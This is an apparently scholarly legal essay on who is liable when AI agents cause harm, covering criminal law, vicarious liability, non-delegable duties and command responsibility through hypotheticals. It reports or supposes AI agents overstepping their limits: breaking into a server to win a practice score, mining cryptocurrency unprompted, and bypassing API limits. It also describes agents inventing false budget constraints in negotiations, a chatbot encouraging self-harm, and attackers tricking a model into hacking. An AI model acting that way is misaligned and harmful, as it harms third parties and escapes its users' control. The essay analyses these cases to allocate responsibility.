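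Courts already convict companies, which have no minds, and this offers a precedent for convicting AI agents. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* also draws this parallel. However, a company has money to lose and managers who want to avoid losing it. Krook asks what punishing an AI agent would involve. If the state shut down one session, the user could open another, and shutting down the whole model would also punish every copy that had done nothing wrong. Convicting the software would formally close the gap in liability, but nobody who could compensate a victim or be deterred would be held answerable.

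### One break-in, three instructions

Suppose that Nadia runs a small training company. A rival, Certa, sells a certification exam and keeps the answers on a private server. Nadia's AI agent guesses an administrator's password, enters the server and copies the answers. Consider what Nadia is guilty of if she had told the agent:

- "Break into Certa's exam server and copy the answers."
- "Get me the answers to Certa's exam, whatever it takes."
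- "Take Certa's practice test and get the best score you can."

In England the main offence is unauthorised access under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person who "causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data commits the offence if they know that the access is unauthorised.

The order to break in is an easy case. Nadia caused a computer to perform a function by starting the agent, so the prosecutor would not need innocent agency, and her words prove both the intent and the knowledge. The agent's choice of password makes no difference. If the agent had entered the wrong server by mistake, that would not help Nadia either, because the Act does not require an intent directed at any particular computer. Real attackers have given such orders. Krook cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese hackers had used its Claude model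 against about thirty targets and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers also had to trick the model into helping, which makes them rather like the smuggler with the unsuspecting courier.

"Whatever it takes" is harder, because Nadia's guilt depends on what she was thinking. If she knew that the answers existed only on Certa's server and that Certa would never share them, she knew that the agent would have to get in without permission. She might instead have hoped that the agent would find a legal way, but been content for it to break in if it couldn't. The judges in *Jogee* said that a jury can find that bank robbers who carry guns intended to shoot if they met resistance, even if they hoped not to. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that Nadia intended a break-in if one proved necessary.

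If Nadia vaguely supposed that the agent might buy a copy from a former candidate, and saw a break-in as only a risk, she did not intend the break-in. She may still have been reckless, which under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. But recklessness is enough only for some offences. In England it is enough for criminal damage but not for unauthorised access, which requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. American prosecutors can also rely on deliberate ignorance, which their courts treat as knowledge. If Nadia strongly suspected that the agent had no permission to enter, and had added "don't tell me how you did it", that remark could help to convict her.

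In the practice test example, Nadia intended nothing illegal. She wasn't reckless either, unless she was aware of the danger, perhaps because the agent had broken into a server to improve its score before. Otherwise, she could only be negligent, which depends on whether a reasonable user would have foreseen the break-in. Krook notes that some steps are easy to foresee, such as an agent opening the email program when told to send an email, but that an agent may take hundreds of steps that its user could not predict. One of Krook's examples is an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during its training, although its researchers wrote that no task prompt had requested this. As more people hear of such incidents, courts could expect more foresight from users.

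Even then, carelessness is seldom a serious crime. The main exception in England is gross negligence manslaughter, for which the judges in *R v Bateman* (1925) required carelessness showing "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it deserved punishment as a crime. If the break-in had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, a prosecutor could at least consider the charge. Nadia's case involves copied exam answers and no death, so she is not guilty of anything.

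If she had given the practice test to a human assistant who hacked the server on their own initiative, the assistant would be guilty. When an AI agent hacks the server, there is an accountability gap because, as *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) puts it, there is no culpable mind at the point of action.

### Agents that recruit humans

Krook is most interested in cases where the innocent agent is a human and the instructions come from software. An AI agent with a payment card can hire people through freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, and agents post jobs directly on RentAHuman. On 13 February 2026, one agent advertised there for someone to meet "my human David" outside Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

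An AI agent could divide a crime into errands as harmless as this one. For a bank robbery, it might pay one person to rent a van and another to drive it somewhere. Krook calls such people taskers. To convict a tasker as an accessory in England, a prosecutor must prove that they knew the essential facts of the crime, although Krook thinks a "don't ask questions" attitude might be enough. A tasker who knew nothing is an innocent agent, and responsibility passes up the chain. If a user planned the robbery, that user is responsible, even though the AI agent hired the tasker.

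But if the user only typed "make me lots of money", there may be no guilty person behind the agent. Krook imagines an agent that responds to this prompt by building a pyramid scheme, which horrifies the user. The user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee this one, and the agent cannot be a defendant. Any tasker who understood the scheme might therefore be the only person a court could convict.

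Krook works through five scenarios like these and asks whether the user, agent, developer and tasker would each be liable. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for the user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. These totals exaggerate the problem, because five of the noes are for the agents, and there is no gap in liability when the user is guilty and the others are innocent. The scenario with an anonymous user is more worrying, because the tasker may be the only human the police can find. Krook expects this to give the police a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible, which could easily lead to misplaced blame.

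### Keepers of dangerous animals

To close the gap, Krook suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, a British statute on harm done by animals. A user who releases an agent "into the wild" would count as its keeper. The user would be strictly liable (without proof of intention or carelessness) if they knew the agent was of a dangerous kind, for instance because it had no safeguards or had behaved criminally before. Krook admits this approach would often fail for an agent with no history of misbehaviour, because its user would have no reason to think it dangerous.

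The actual Act has separate rules for tigers and dogs. A tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does, whether or not it has ever attacked anyone, because the species is dangerous. For a dog, the victim normally has to show that the keeper knew of the trait that made it dangerous. Krook requires knowledge, and so in effect treats AI agents like dogs. A legislature that treated them like tigers would close more of the gap, but it would also make Nadia strictly liable for the practice test.

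The Animals Act is also about compensation, so the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a better model for criminal law. Under the 1991 Act, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits an offence, whatever the owner intended. Parliament made the offence one of failing to control the dog, rather than treating the dog's bite as the owner's own act.

Krook would extend strict liability to taskers for risks that are common knowledge. This seems harsh on someone who accepted a small fee to rent a van and could not see the rest of the plan.

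### Inferring intent from the agent's behaviour

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, address the gap through the concept of intent. They point out that courts cannot observe intentions directly, so they infer them from conduct, and that courts convict companies by attributing employees' knowledge to the firm. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a human principal, without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

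They offer five factors for deciding when to do so: how much initiative the system showed, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was.

They also ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a small web service in a test environment with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, it kept changing its approach but never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

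For a case like Nadia's, the negotiations are more useful evidence than the web service trials. The trials show that an agent sticks to its goal, but the question about the practice test is what means the agent will use. The negotiating agents chose a dishonest means without being told to, though bluffing about a budget is very different from breaking into a server.

One objection to attributing an agent's intentions to its user in criminal cases is that courts would punish people for intentions they never had. Nadia wanted a good score on a practice test, and her agent's determination, however strong, is not evidence that she meant to hack anyone.

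Gervais and Nay largely avoid this objection because they do not propose to transfer the agent's intention in criminal law. They say that a system's conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in a criminal trial, and that stretching the concept of a guilty mind too far would damage the credibility of criminal law. They argue that prosecutors should instead look at choices humans made, above all the decision to deploy. Someone who releases an agent into a high-risk field, knowing that it pursues goals in ways they cannot fully control, may be reckless even without foreseeing the exact harm. A company that deliberately avoids testing its agent may be wilfully blind. Gervais and Nay also suggest endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a serious risk even if no harm follows. They want civil liability and regulation to be the main responses, with criminal law as a backstop.

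In a footnote, they accept innocent agency for less capable AI used as an instrument of crime. Hallevy limits the doctrine in a similar way. The limit is hard to justify, because Nadia's order to break in would be just as criminal if she gave it to the most capable agent.

Their answer is fair to defendants, but it leaves much of the gap open. A reckless user is guilty only of offences for which recklessness is enough, and in England unauthorised access is not one of them. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence about agents accumulates, people who deploy them will find it harder to deny that they knew the risks. That is convincing for developers, who test their agents and read the results, but less so for Nadia. Recklessness depends on what she was actually aware of, and a warning she never read shows at most that she was careless.

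An endangerment offence would do more, because a court could convict a developer for releasing an agent it had seen break into servers during testing. Nadia would still be innocent, and Certa would have to seek compensation in the civil courts.

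## Vicarious liability: control over how the work is done

If Nadia had given the practice test to an employee who hacked Certa's server to get a better score, Certa might have been able to recover its losses from Nadia, even though she had done nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. The employee is liable too, but the employer is more likely to have money or insurance. Because AI agents now do work that employees would otherwise do, several legal scholars have asked whether users should pay for their agents' mistakes in the same way.

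The victim of a human worker has to prove three things, in this order:

- Another person committed a civil wrong, such as negligence.
- That person was the defendant's employee, or had a relationship with the defendant much like employment.
- The wrong fell within the scope of the work.

Control matters mainly for deciding who is an employee. Vicarious liability only adds a defendant to an existing claim, so the employee must first have committed a wrong. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, quotes a 2009 District of Columbia judgment holding that an employer's liability is "limited to that of the servant", which means the employer is not liable if the servant is not.

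### Employees and independent contractors

An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to produce it. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, unless the client chose the contractor carelessly or one of a few other exceptions applies.

In the United States, section 220 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) defines a servant, the older word for an employee, as someone whose physical conduct in doing the work is subject to the employer's control or right to control. It lists ten factors for courts to weigh, including how far the employer may direct the details, whether the worker has a distinct occupation, how much skill the work takes, who supplies the tools and workplace, how long the job lasts, and whether the pay is by time or by the job. Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) (2006) defines an employee as an agent whose principal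 "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work.

Under both versions, an employer does not have to give orders to count as one. A hospital is liable if a surgeon it employs cuts carelessly, even though its managers could not tell the surgeon where to cut.

UK courts give control less weight. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), Lord Burrows, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, asked whether the relationship was employment or akin to it. Control is one relevant feature, along with pay, how integral the work is to the organisation, who benefits from it, how appointments begin and end, and whether there is a hierarchy.

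Vicarious liability doesn't cover contractors in the UK either, even when this leaves victims with nobody to sue. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), a doctor had allegedly assaulted job applicants during medical examinations that the bank required. The doctor had died and his estate had been distributed, but the Supreme Court held that the bank was not liable, because he had been in business on his own account.

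### Frolics and detours

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London, and the cart's owner said the cart was not supposed to be there. Baron Parke told the jury that the owner would be liable if his servant had made a detour to see a friend while on the owner's business, but not if the servant had gone "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian.

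Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) has a modern version of this rule. An act is outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

The UK Supreme Court considered frolics again in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Morrisons had asked an internal auditor to send payroll data to its external auditors. He did, but also kept a copy and published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online because he resented the company for disciplining him. Two lower courts held Morrisons liable, but the Supreme Court disagreed because he was pursuing a vendetta rather than trying, even misguidedly, to further its business.

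The test in *Morrison*, which the court restated in *BXB*, is whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the worker was authorised to do that it can fairly be regarded as done in the course of the work. In *BXB*, an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation had raped a member who was also a close friend. The court found that his role was akin to employment, but that the organisation was not liable because the crime was not closely enough connected with that role.

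Motive is important in these cases, and an AI agent may not have a comparable one. If an agent with the auditor's task published the payroll file because it misread an instruction to share it, the user could not point to a grudge to separate the publication from the assigned work. The user would therefore have a weaker argument against liability than Morrisons had.

### One task, three workers

Rosa owns a building with her bookshop upstairs and a violin maker's workshop below. One Friday in January she tells a worker, "Cut the heating bill," and goes away for the weekend. The worker checks the forecast, sees that it will be minus ten degrees, and switches off the heating because that saves the most money. A pipe bursts and ruins the violins.

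If the worker is Rosa's caretaker, the violin maker can sue the caretaker for negligence. Rosa is vicariously liable because he is her employee and was doing the job she had given him, even though he did it badly. She is liable even though she let him choose the method.

If the worker is a heating engineer who runs a separate business, the violin maker can sue the engineer, who probably has insurance. Rosa is not vicariously liable, and would have to pay only if she had been at fault herself, for instance by hiring someone she knew to be incompetent.

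Now suppose the worker is an AI agent with access to the thermostats. The violin maker cannot sue it because it is not a legal person. Rosa might be negligent if she gave an untested agent unlimited access during a frost. But if she chose a reputable agent that had managed the heating well for a year, and had no reason to expect trouble, a negligence claim against her would probably fail. The violin maker then bears the loss unless the developer was at fault. This is an accountability gap, because either human worker would have been liable.

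### Why vague instructions can protect the user

Rosa's wording affects her own liability. If she had said "Turn the heating off until Monday", the careless decision would have been hers, and the violin maker could have sued her for it no matter who turned the dial. With "Cut the heating bill", the worker makes that decision. With "Save the building some money", the worker might do something largely unrelated to heating, and a court would be more likely to call it a frolic.

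Rosa gains little from giving a caretaker vague instructions, because she is liable for the caretaker's choices as well as her own. If she gives vague instructions to an independent engineer, responsibility shifts to the engineer. If she gives them to an AI agent, responsibility also shifts away from her, but there is no human worker to take it on. A user who reads and approves each step could therefore be in a worse legal position than one who types a single sentence and leaves the agent unsupervised. Negligence law corrects this only when leaving the agent unsupervised was itself careless.

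Vague instructions can narrow a principal's responsibility for accidents under the contractor rule, but they tend to widen it for contracts under the law of authority, which determines when an agent's deals bind the principal. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) return to the example of the overnight document, but this time the employer says only that it is urgent and sets no price limit. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when UPS would have cost $100. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, since an agent may do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. A principal who leaves a lot to an agent's discretion may regret it, but has to accept any reasonable choice.

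### An unused right of control

However, the comparison between an AI agent and a contractor has a weakness: it treats Rosa's silence about the method as if she had no right to choose it. An engineer could insist on choosing the method, but the AI agent has no such right, and Rosa could have told it at any moment to keep the pipes above eight degrees. As with the surgeon, the lack of detailed orders does not settle the question.

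Applying some of the factors in section 220 to Rosa's three workers gives the following picture.

| Factor | Caretaker | Heating engineer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to direct details | Rosa | The engineer | Rosa, within the provider's limits |
| Separate business | No | Yes | No |
| Special skill | Some | A lot | Potentially a lot |
| Tools | Rosa's | The engineer's | Rosa's thermostats, the provider's model and servers |
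| Length of work | Ongoing | One job | Either |
| Payment | By time | By the job | A subscription or usage fee, paid to the provider |

On these factors the agent looks more like the caretaker than the engineer, mainly because Rosa has the right to direct the details of its work. That right is incomplete, since the company providing the agent can also give it instructions, which Rosa may never see. Desai and Riedl cite the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave and ranks the platform's instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's. In one example, a shop's assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product. Desai and Riedl argue that if such a system were an agent in the legal sense, it would be the shop's agent, not the customer's.

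But setting general rules may not be enough to make a provider the employer. In *Kerl v Rasmussen* (2004), a worker at an Arby's restaurant walked out during his shift and shot two people. The victims' side sued Arby's, which had licensed its brand to the restaurant's owner, over the owner's supervision of the worker. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Arby's was not vicariously liable, because its quality standards did not give it control over how the restaurant supervised staff. By analogy, forbidding illegal uses of an agent does not give its provider control over how the agent heats Rosa's building.

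If courts take the right of control seriously, vague instructions do not turn an AI agent into a contractor, and the user is not rewarded for vagueness. But this shows only that Rosa's relationship with the agent resembles employment. To hold her vicariously liable, the violin maker must still show that another person committed a wrong.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed this point in a July 2026 legal statement on harms that nobody caused deliberately, under the private law of England and Wales. The statement does not bind courts but will probably influence them. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that the panel defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an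 AI system does, because a system without legal personality cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could answer.

An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. If Rosa's caretaker had set up the agent carelessly, the violin maker could sue Rosa. A business whose staff delegate their work to AI agents is therefore more exposed to liability than a sole trader who uses the same agents directly, even if the agents make identical mistakes.

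The panel's reasoning is orthodox, but courts have not always strictly required that the worker be liable. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband and wife worked in the same pub, and the wife fell through a trapdoor that he had carelessly left open. The law at the time did not allow a wife to sue her husband for negligence, but the Court of Appeal still held their employer liable. An employer can therefore be liable for a worker whom the victim cannot sue. However, the husband had still been careless, whereas English law has no concept of a careless machine. Judges could rely on the case to extend the doctrine, but it does not require them to.

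Without vicarious liability, most victims would have to prove negligence by a user or developer. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the panel's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when acting autonomously. That could help the violin maker. But Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict.

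The panel rejected one argument developers might make, that the agent's own choice breaks the chain of causation between their carelessness and the harm. According to Mandagere, the panel compared an autonomous AI to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves matches with a small child who starts a fire, the child's decision to strike one does not usually excuse the adult. The comparison also shows how much the panel leaves to negligence, because under English law, parents are not vicariously liable for their children, and a victim has to show that the parents themselves were careless.

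The panel suggested ways around some problems of proof. If a developer should have recorded certain inputs and did not, a court may judge the victim's evidence more generously. When several careless parties together cause one harm, a victim may be able to recover from a party whose carelessness materially contributed to it, even if that carelessness would not have caused the harm alone. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the panel's example of two waste plants, one run by human employees and the other by an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount into a river, and only the combined discharge exceeds a threshold. These suggestions depend on someone having been careless, so they do not help the violin maker if Rosa and the developer both took reasonable care.

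### Non-delegable duties

The panel's final statement discusses non-delegable duties, which the consultation draft did not, according to Mills & Reeve, another law firm. Someone who owes such a duty can give the work to another person but remains responsible for whether that person does it carefully. Mandagere lists the panel's examples: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to treat its patients, and duties concerning roadworks that endanger road users.

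The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by independent contractors. The Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, so it would be liable if the contractors had been negligent. The court set out five features of such cases: the victim is especially vulnerable or dependent; an existing relationship places the victim in the defendant's care; the victim cannot control how the defendant performs its duties; the defendant has delegated a function that is integral to the duty; and the person performing that function has been negligent.

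Control matters here too, but it is control over the victim. The council was responsible because it had charge of the girl, whether or not it could tell the swimming teacher what to do. An organisation therefore cannot reduce its responsibility by giving loose instructions and letting the contractor, or the AI agent, choose the method.

In the panel's example, an NHS trust buys an AI diagnostic tool, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is integral to the care it has undertaken to provide. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that the trust could then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability: UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026), the panel thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing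 the use of AI.

This is a promising answer for patients, but *Woodland* does not fully support it. The court required negligence by whoever performed the delegated function, and software cannot be negligent in law. The trust example avoids this difficulty by assuming a defect that may be the developer's fault. If the developer was also careful, a court would have to decide whether the tool's poor performance is enough for liability. It might say that a hospital must provide careful treatment and that treatment below the standard of a competent doctor is a breach, whether a person or software delivered it. That would be sensible, but it would extend the existing rule.

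Non-delegable duties are rare. Rosa's duty as an employer might have applied if the frozen pipe had injured her shop assistant, but the violin maker is a neighbour who was never in her care. The same is true of most strangers who receive an agent's messages or suffer from its mistakes online.

### Treating the AI agent as an employee

Lior would close the gap by extending *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. In Lior's view, an AI system is like a human agent who has no money to pay damages. The victim needs somebody else to sue, and the threat of liability affects only the human principal. Lior prefers strict liability to negligence partly because it affects how much people use AI as well as how carefully they use it. Each additional agent increases a careful user's risk of having to pay damages under strict liability, but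 not under negligence.

Lior accepts that this is not strictly vicarious liability, since the AI system cannot be liable. The principal is primarily liable for the system's acts. The distinction may not matter to the victim, but it can affect whether the principal's insurance pays.

Lior discusses a more limited proposal by Yavar Bathaee, which would apply *respondeat superior* when AI operates autonomously in settings that are critical or likely to put others at risk, and a more lenient approach elsewhere. Lior objects that the boundary between these settings is unclear and that an opaque system can impose risks on others in either one.

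Lior would have courts identify the principal by examining who was involved with the system, who supervised and monitored it, and who could direct it. Lior expects the principal to be the designer or manufacturer more often while a technology is new, and the owner or operator more often once it is widespread. In one example, a security robot runs over a small child. The shopping centre that owns the robot and chooses its patrol route is probably the principal. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is also a principal. Lior would make several principals jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

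Deciding this case by case is flexible, but Rosa would not know before an accident whether she was her agent's principal, so she could not easily tell whether to buy insurance. Lior considers having a statute name the principal in advance, but rejects this because the degree of control varies too much.

Lior also argues that an AI agent cannot go on a frolic, because it exists only to serve, whereas human servants have lives outside work. Its characteristic fault, on this view, is "excessive loyalty", meaning that it pursues a task by bizarre or extreme means. This describes Rosa's agent and Heyneman's well, but it is harder to apply to the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency unprompted. Whatever the explanation, some agents evidently do things that serve no purpose of the user's.

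Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. An employer is strictly liable for an employee's wrong, but only if the employee committed one. If the caretaker had turned off the heating before a weekend forecast to be mild, and a freak frost had followed, neither he nor Rosa would be liable. A rule that made Rosa pay for every harm her AI agent caused would treat her more harshly than if she had employed a person, and could misplace blame.

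The simplest solution would be for courts to ask whether a human employee who did what the agent did, with the same information, would have committed a wrong. Rosa would pay if the agent turned off the heating when the forecast was minus ten, because an employee who did that would have been negligent, but not if it did so before a mild weekend. Courts would not have to pretend that the agent had a mind or a duty of its own. This works well for negligence, which courts judge by comparison with a reasonable person, but not for deceit and other wrongs that depend on what the wrongdoer knew.

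### Enterprise risk instead of control

Extending the doctrine in this way also needs a justification. Lord Pearce said in 1965 that vicarious liability had grown from "social convenience and rough justice" rather than any clear principle. *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (1COR Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2023) presents his remark as still apt. One popular justification is enterprise risk, the idea that those who run an activity for their own benefit should bear the cost of its characteristic accidents, whether or not they could have controlled the person who caused them.

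The classic American example is *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968). A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to a ship in dry dock, turned wheels on the dock wall that opened valves and flooded the dock. His act did not serve the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court still held the government liable because damage to the dock by sailors coming back from leave was a risk characteristic of the Coast Guard's activity.

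For AI agents, enterprise risk has the advantage that liability no longer depends on how clear the instructions were. Taking an instruction too literally, or choosing an extreme means to a modest goal, is a characteristic risk of using agents. A company that saves on wages by running hundreds of them could fairly be asked to pay for the accidents they cause and to insure against them.

The argument is less convincing for someone who uses an agent once to book a family holiday, and it applies at least as well to the developer, whose business is selling agents. Courts would need another principle to choose between the user and the developer. UK judges have also become less willing to reason this way. In *BXB*, Lord Burrows treated the policies behind vicarious liability as a final check in difficult cases, and did not accept that an organisation should pay because it has more money. The Restatement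 (Third) likewise kept the test of whether the employee meant to serve the employer.

### Moving liability to the developer

Yao uses the same employment doctrines as Lior but usually places liability on the developer. When a user states a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, so the user is not automatically liable for the means. Liability should fall on the developer or deployer that allowed the agent so much freedom, which Yao compares to a firm that gives a contractor dangerous tools and fails to restrict their use.

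On this view, Heyneman did not authorise a five-figure commitment by asking his agent for a speaking slot at Davos. If the agent could negotiate without spending caps, limits on its authority or suitable requests for confirmation, the companies behind it may be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given it general authority to sign contracts or make payments, he might bear part of the loss.

Yao reserves the term "computational frolic" for cases in which the agent replaces the user's goal with another one. The example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually begins, unprompted, to encourage a vulnerable user to harm themselves. The user would not be liable for the chatbot's frolic, just as an employer is not liable for an employee's, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

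Yao is right that developers can often prevent these harms most easily, since they can build in a confirmation step once for everyone. But the analogies do not show that the developer should be liable. When a client escapes liability for a contractor, the contractor pays, and after a frolic the employee pays. The maker of their tools pays only if it did something wrong or the tools were defective. Yao has to add product liability to hold the developer liable, and that would apply with or without a frolic. The chatbot is also an odd example, because the user is the victim and so has no liability to escape.

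Product liability may not be strict enough to close the gap either. In most American states, a plaintiff claiming a defective design must show something like a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A developer that already had good confirmation steps could therefore win even though its agent caused harm. In England, according to SCL, strict product liability typically covers only AI inside a physical product and excludes most standalone AI services, although the Law Commission is reviewing this.

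The contractor comparison also overlooks control that the user has a right to exercise but doesn't. Yao says the user exercises no control over the agent's path, which was true of Heyneman while he slept, but American employment law would also count his right to specify that path. A court following the usual test would therefore have some reason to hold the user partly responsible, even where the developer deserves most of the responsibility.

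### Agency law as a specification for software

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. Agency law depends on consent, which software cannot give, and it relies on the threat of lost pay or lawsuits to discipline human agents, which has no effect on a program. They also worry that treating software as a legal agent would encourage companies to use it to avoid liability, as Air Canada tried to do. They propose using agency law as a list of problems that engineers should design AI agents to avoid.

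In some respects, software can meet this specification better than people do. A human agent has a duty to pass on relevant information but can easily withhold it, while engineers can make a program report every step. Technical controls can also limit an agent's authority. AI agents usually act through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange requests in a fixed format. A shop's API can refuse an order without valid payment details, and a bank can alert the customer to a large purchase.

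Desai and Riedl would make loyalty one of the aims of AI training, so that an agent does not favour a seller to benefit the agent's maker. They also want agents to learn when to ask about the scope of their authority before starting and when to ask for confirmation before acting. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but Desai and Riedl warn that constant requests would frustrate users.

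This approach is most convincing for online shopping, where the seller, the bank and the card company must all cooperate and can each stop a bad transaction. APIs are a weaker barrier for agents that operate a computer directly. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw, which can run commands on its user's machine, gets around limits that depend on an agent not knowing about other APIs.

People who never deal with the agent get less protection. The violin maker could not reject Rosa's heating plan through an API or reverse a payment afterwards. The agent's loyalty to Rosa would not have helped, since it was saving her money in a way that harmed a neighbour. A confirmation step might have helped if its designers had counted switching off the heating in a frost as a significant action and Rosa had read the message in time.

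## Command responsibility: the power to prevent and the failure to use it

Rosa never told anyone to freeze a pipe. She could have stopped the agent at any time that weekend, but she wasn't watching it. Under command responsibility, a court can convict a superior in roughly her position, who neither ordered a crime nor took part in it but failed to stop the people who did, despite being able to. International courts apply the doctrine only to war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, so it does not cover Rosa's case. It is relevant to AI agents because it depends on the ability to stop an act, and a person who gives an agent a loose instruction often has little control beyond that ability.

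Prosecutors have to prove three things about the superior:

- Effective control: the superior had the actual ability to prevent or punish the subordinates' crimes.
- Knowledge: the superior knew about the crimes, or had enough warning that the law treats them as if they knew.
- Failure to act: the superior did not take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the people who committed them.

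Prosecutors must also prove that the subordinates committed a crime. This is seldom the main dispute in trials of military commanders, but it is the biggest difficulty when the subordinate is software.

### Yamashita's lost army

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before American troops landed. Over the following months, Japanese forces killed enormous numbers of civilians and prisoners. The charges against Yamashita listed 123 items, and the first alone concerned more than 25,000 people in Batangas Province. Prosecutors charged him with failing in his duty to control his troops, and did not allege that he had ordered any of these crimes. An American military commission sentenced him to hang.

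In 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene in Yamashita's case. Chief Justice Stone reasoned that the law of war relies largely on commanders to protect civilians, and that this protection would fail if commanders could neglect to restrain their troops without being punished. He concluded that a commander must take whatever measures are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances. The court left the military commission to decide whether Yamashita had done so.

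Justice Murphy, dissenting, thought Yamashita had very little power left. In his paraphrase of the charge, the Americans had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control of his men, and were now condemning him for lacking control. Murphy also objected that the charge did not accuse Yamashita of knowing about the atrocities. According to a law report in the Legal Tools database, the prosecution argued at trial that he "knew or must have known". Justice Rutledge, also dissenting, complained that nobody could tell whether the commission had convicted Yamashita of deliberately doing nothing or of negligently failing to find out.

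### How much control and how much knowledge

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia settled what counts as effective control in the *Čelebići* appeal (2001), which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia. *Superior responsibility*, a case-law digest from the tribunal's UN successor, the IRMCT, defines effective control as "a material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct ...". A formal title is not enough, although judges may presume that a person with legal authority has effective control unless the evidence suggests otherwise.

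Influence is not enough either. IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence* records that the judges found too little support in state practice and earlier decisions for convicting superiors who had substantial influence but could neither prevent nor punish crimes. This distinction helped Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician. In extracts published by the Case Matrix Network, the trial judges said he had tremendous influence and sometimes gave orders to troops, but they found that he was not the troops' superior and convicted him on other grounds.

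The tribunal's statute covered superiors who knew of the crimes or "had reason to know". The *Čelebići* judges took the second phrase to mean that the superior had information that should have put them on notice. They declined to punish superiors merely for failing to look for information. In *Hadžihasanović and Kubura* (2008), the appeals judges added that the information must be alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A superior who left an earlier crime unpunished does not automatically meet this test, but judges may take that failure into account.

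Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets different standards for military commanders and civilian superiors. A military commander can be guilty if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes, which is usually read to include careless ignorance. A civilian superior must have known, or have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, and the crimes must concern activities within that superior's effective responsibility and control. In either case, the superior must also have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power.

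### Bemba's inquiries

The ICC's best-known decision on necessary and reasonable measures concerned Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese militia that fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. According to the ICC's *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018), the trial judges convicted him in 2016 of crimes his troops had committed, including murder and rape, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

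Bemba had set up an inquiry and two later fact-finding missions, given a speech to his troops, and written to a UN representative, and his militia had held a court martial. The trial judges thought these measures inadequate and suspected that he mainly wanted to protect the militia's image. The first inquiry led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for pillaging minor items and small sums of money. The judges listed other things he could have done, such as training and supervising his troops properly, giving them clearer orders, and moving them away from civilians. Bemba argued on appeal that the judges had compiled this list with the benefit of hindsight (ICC, 2018).

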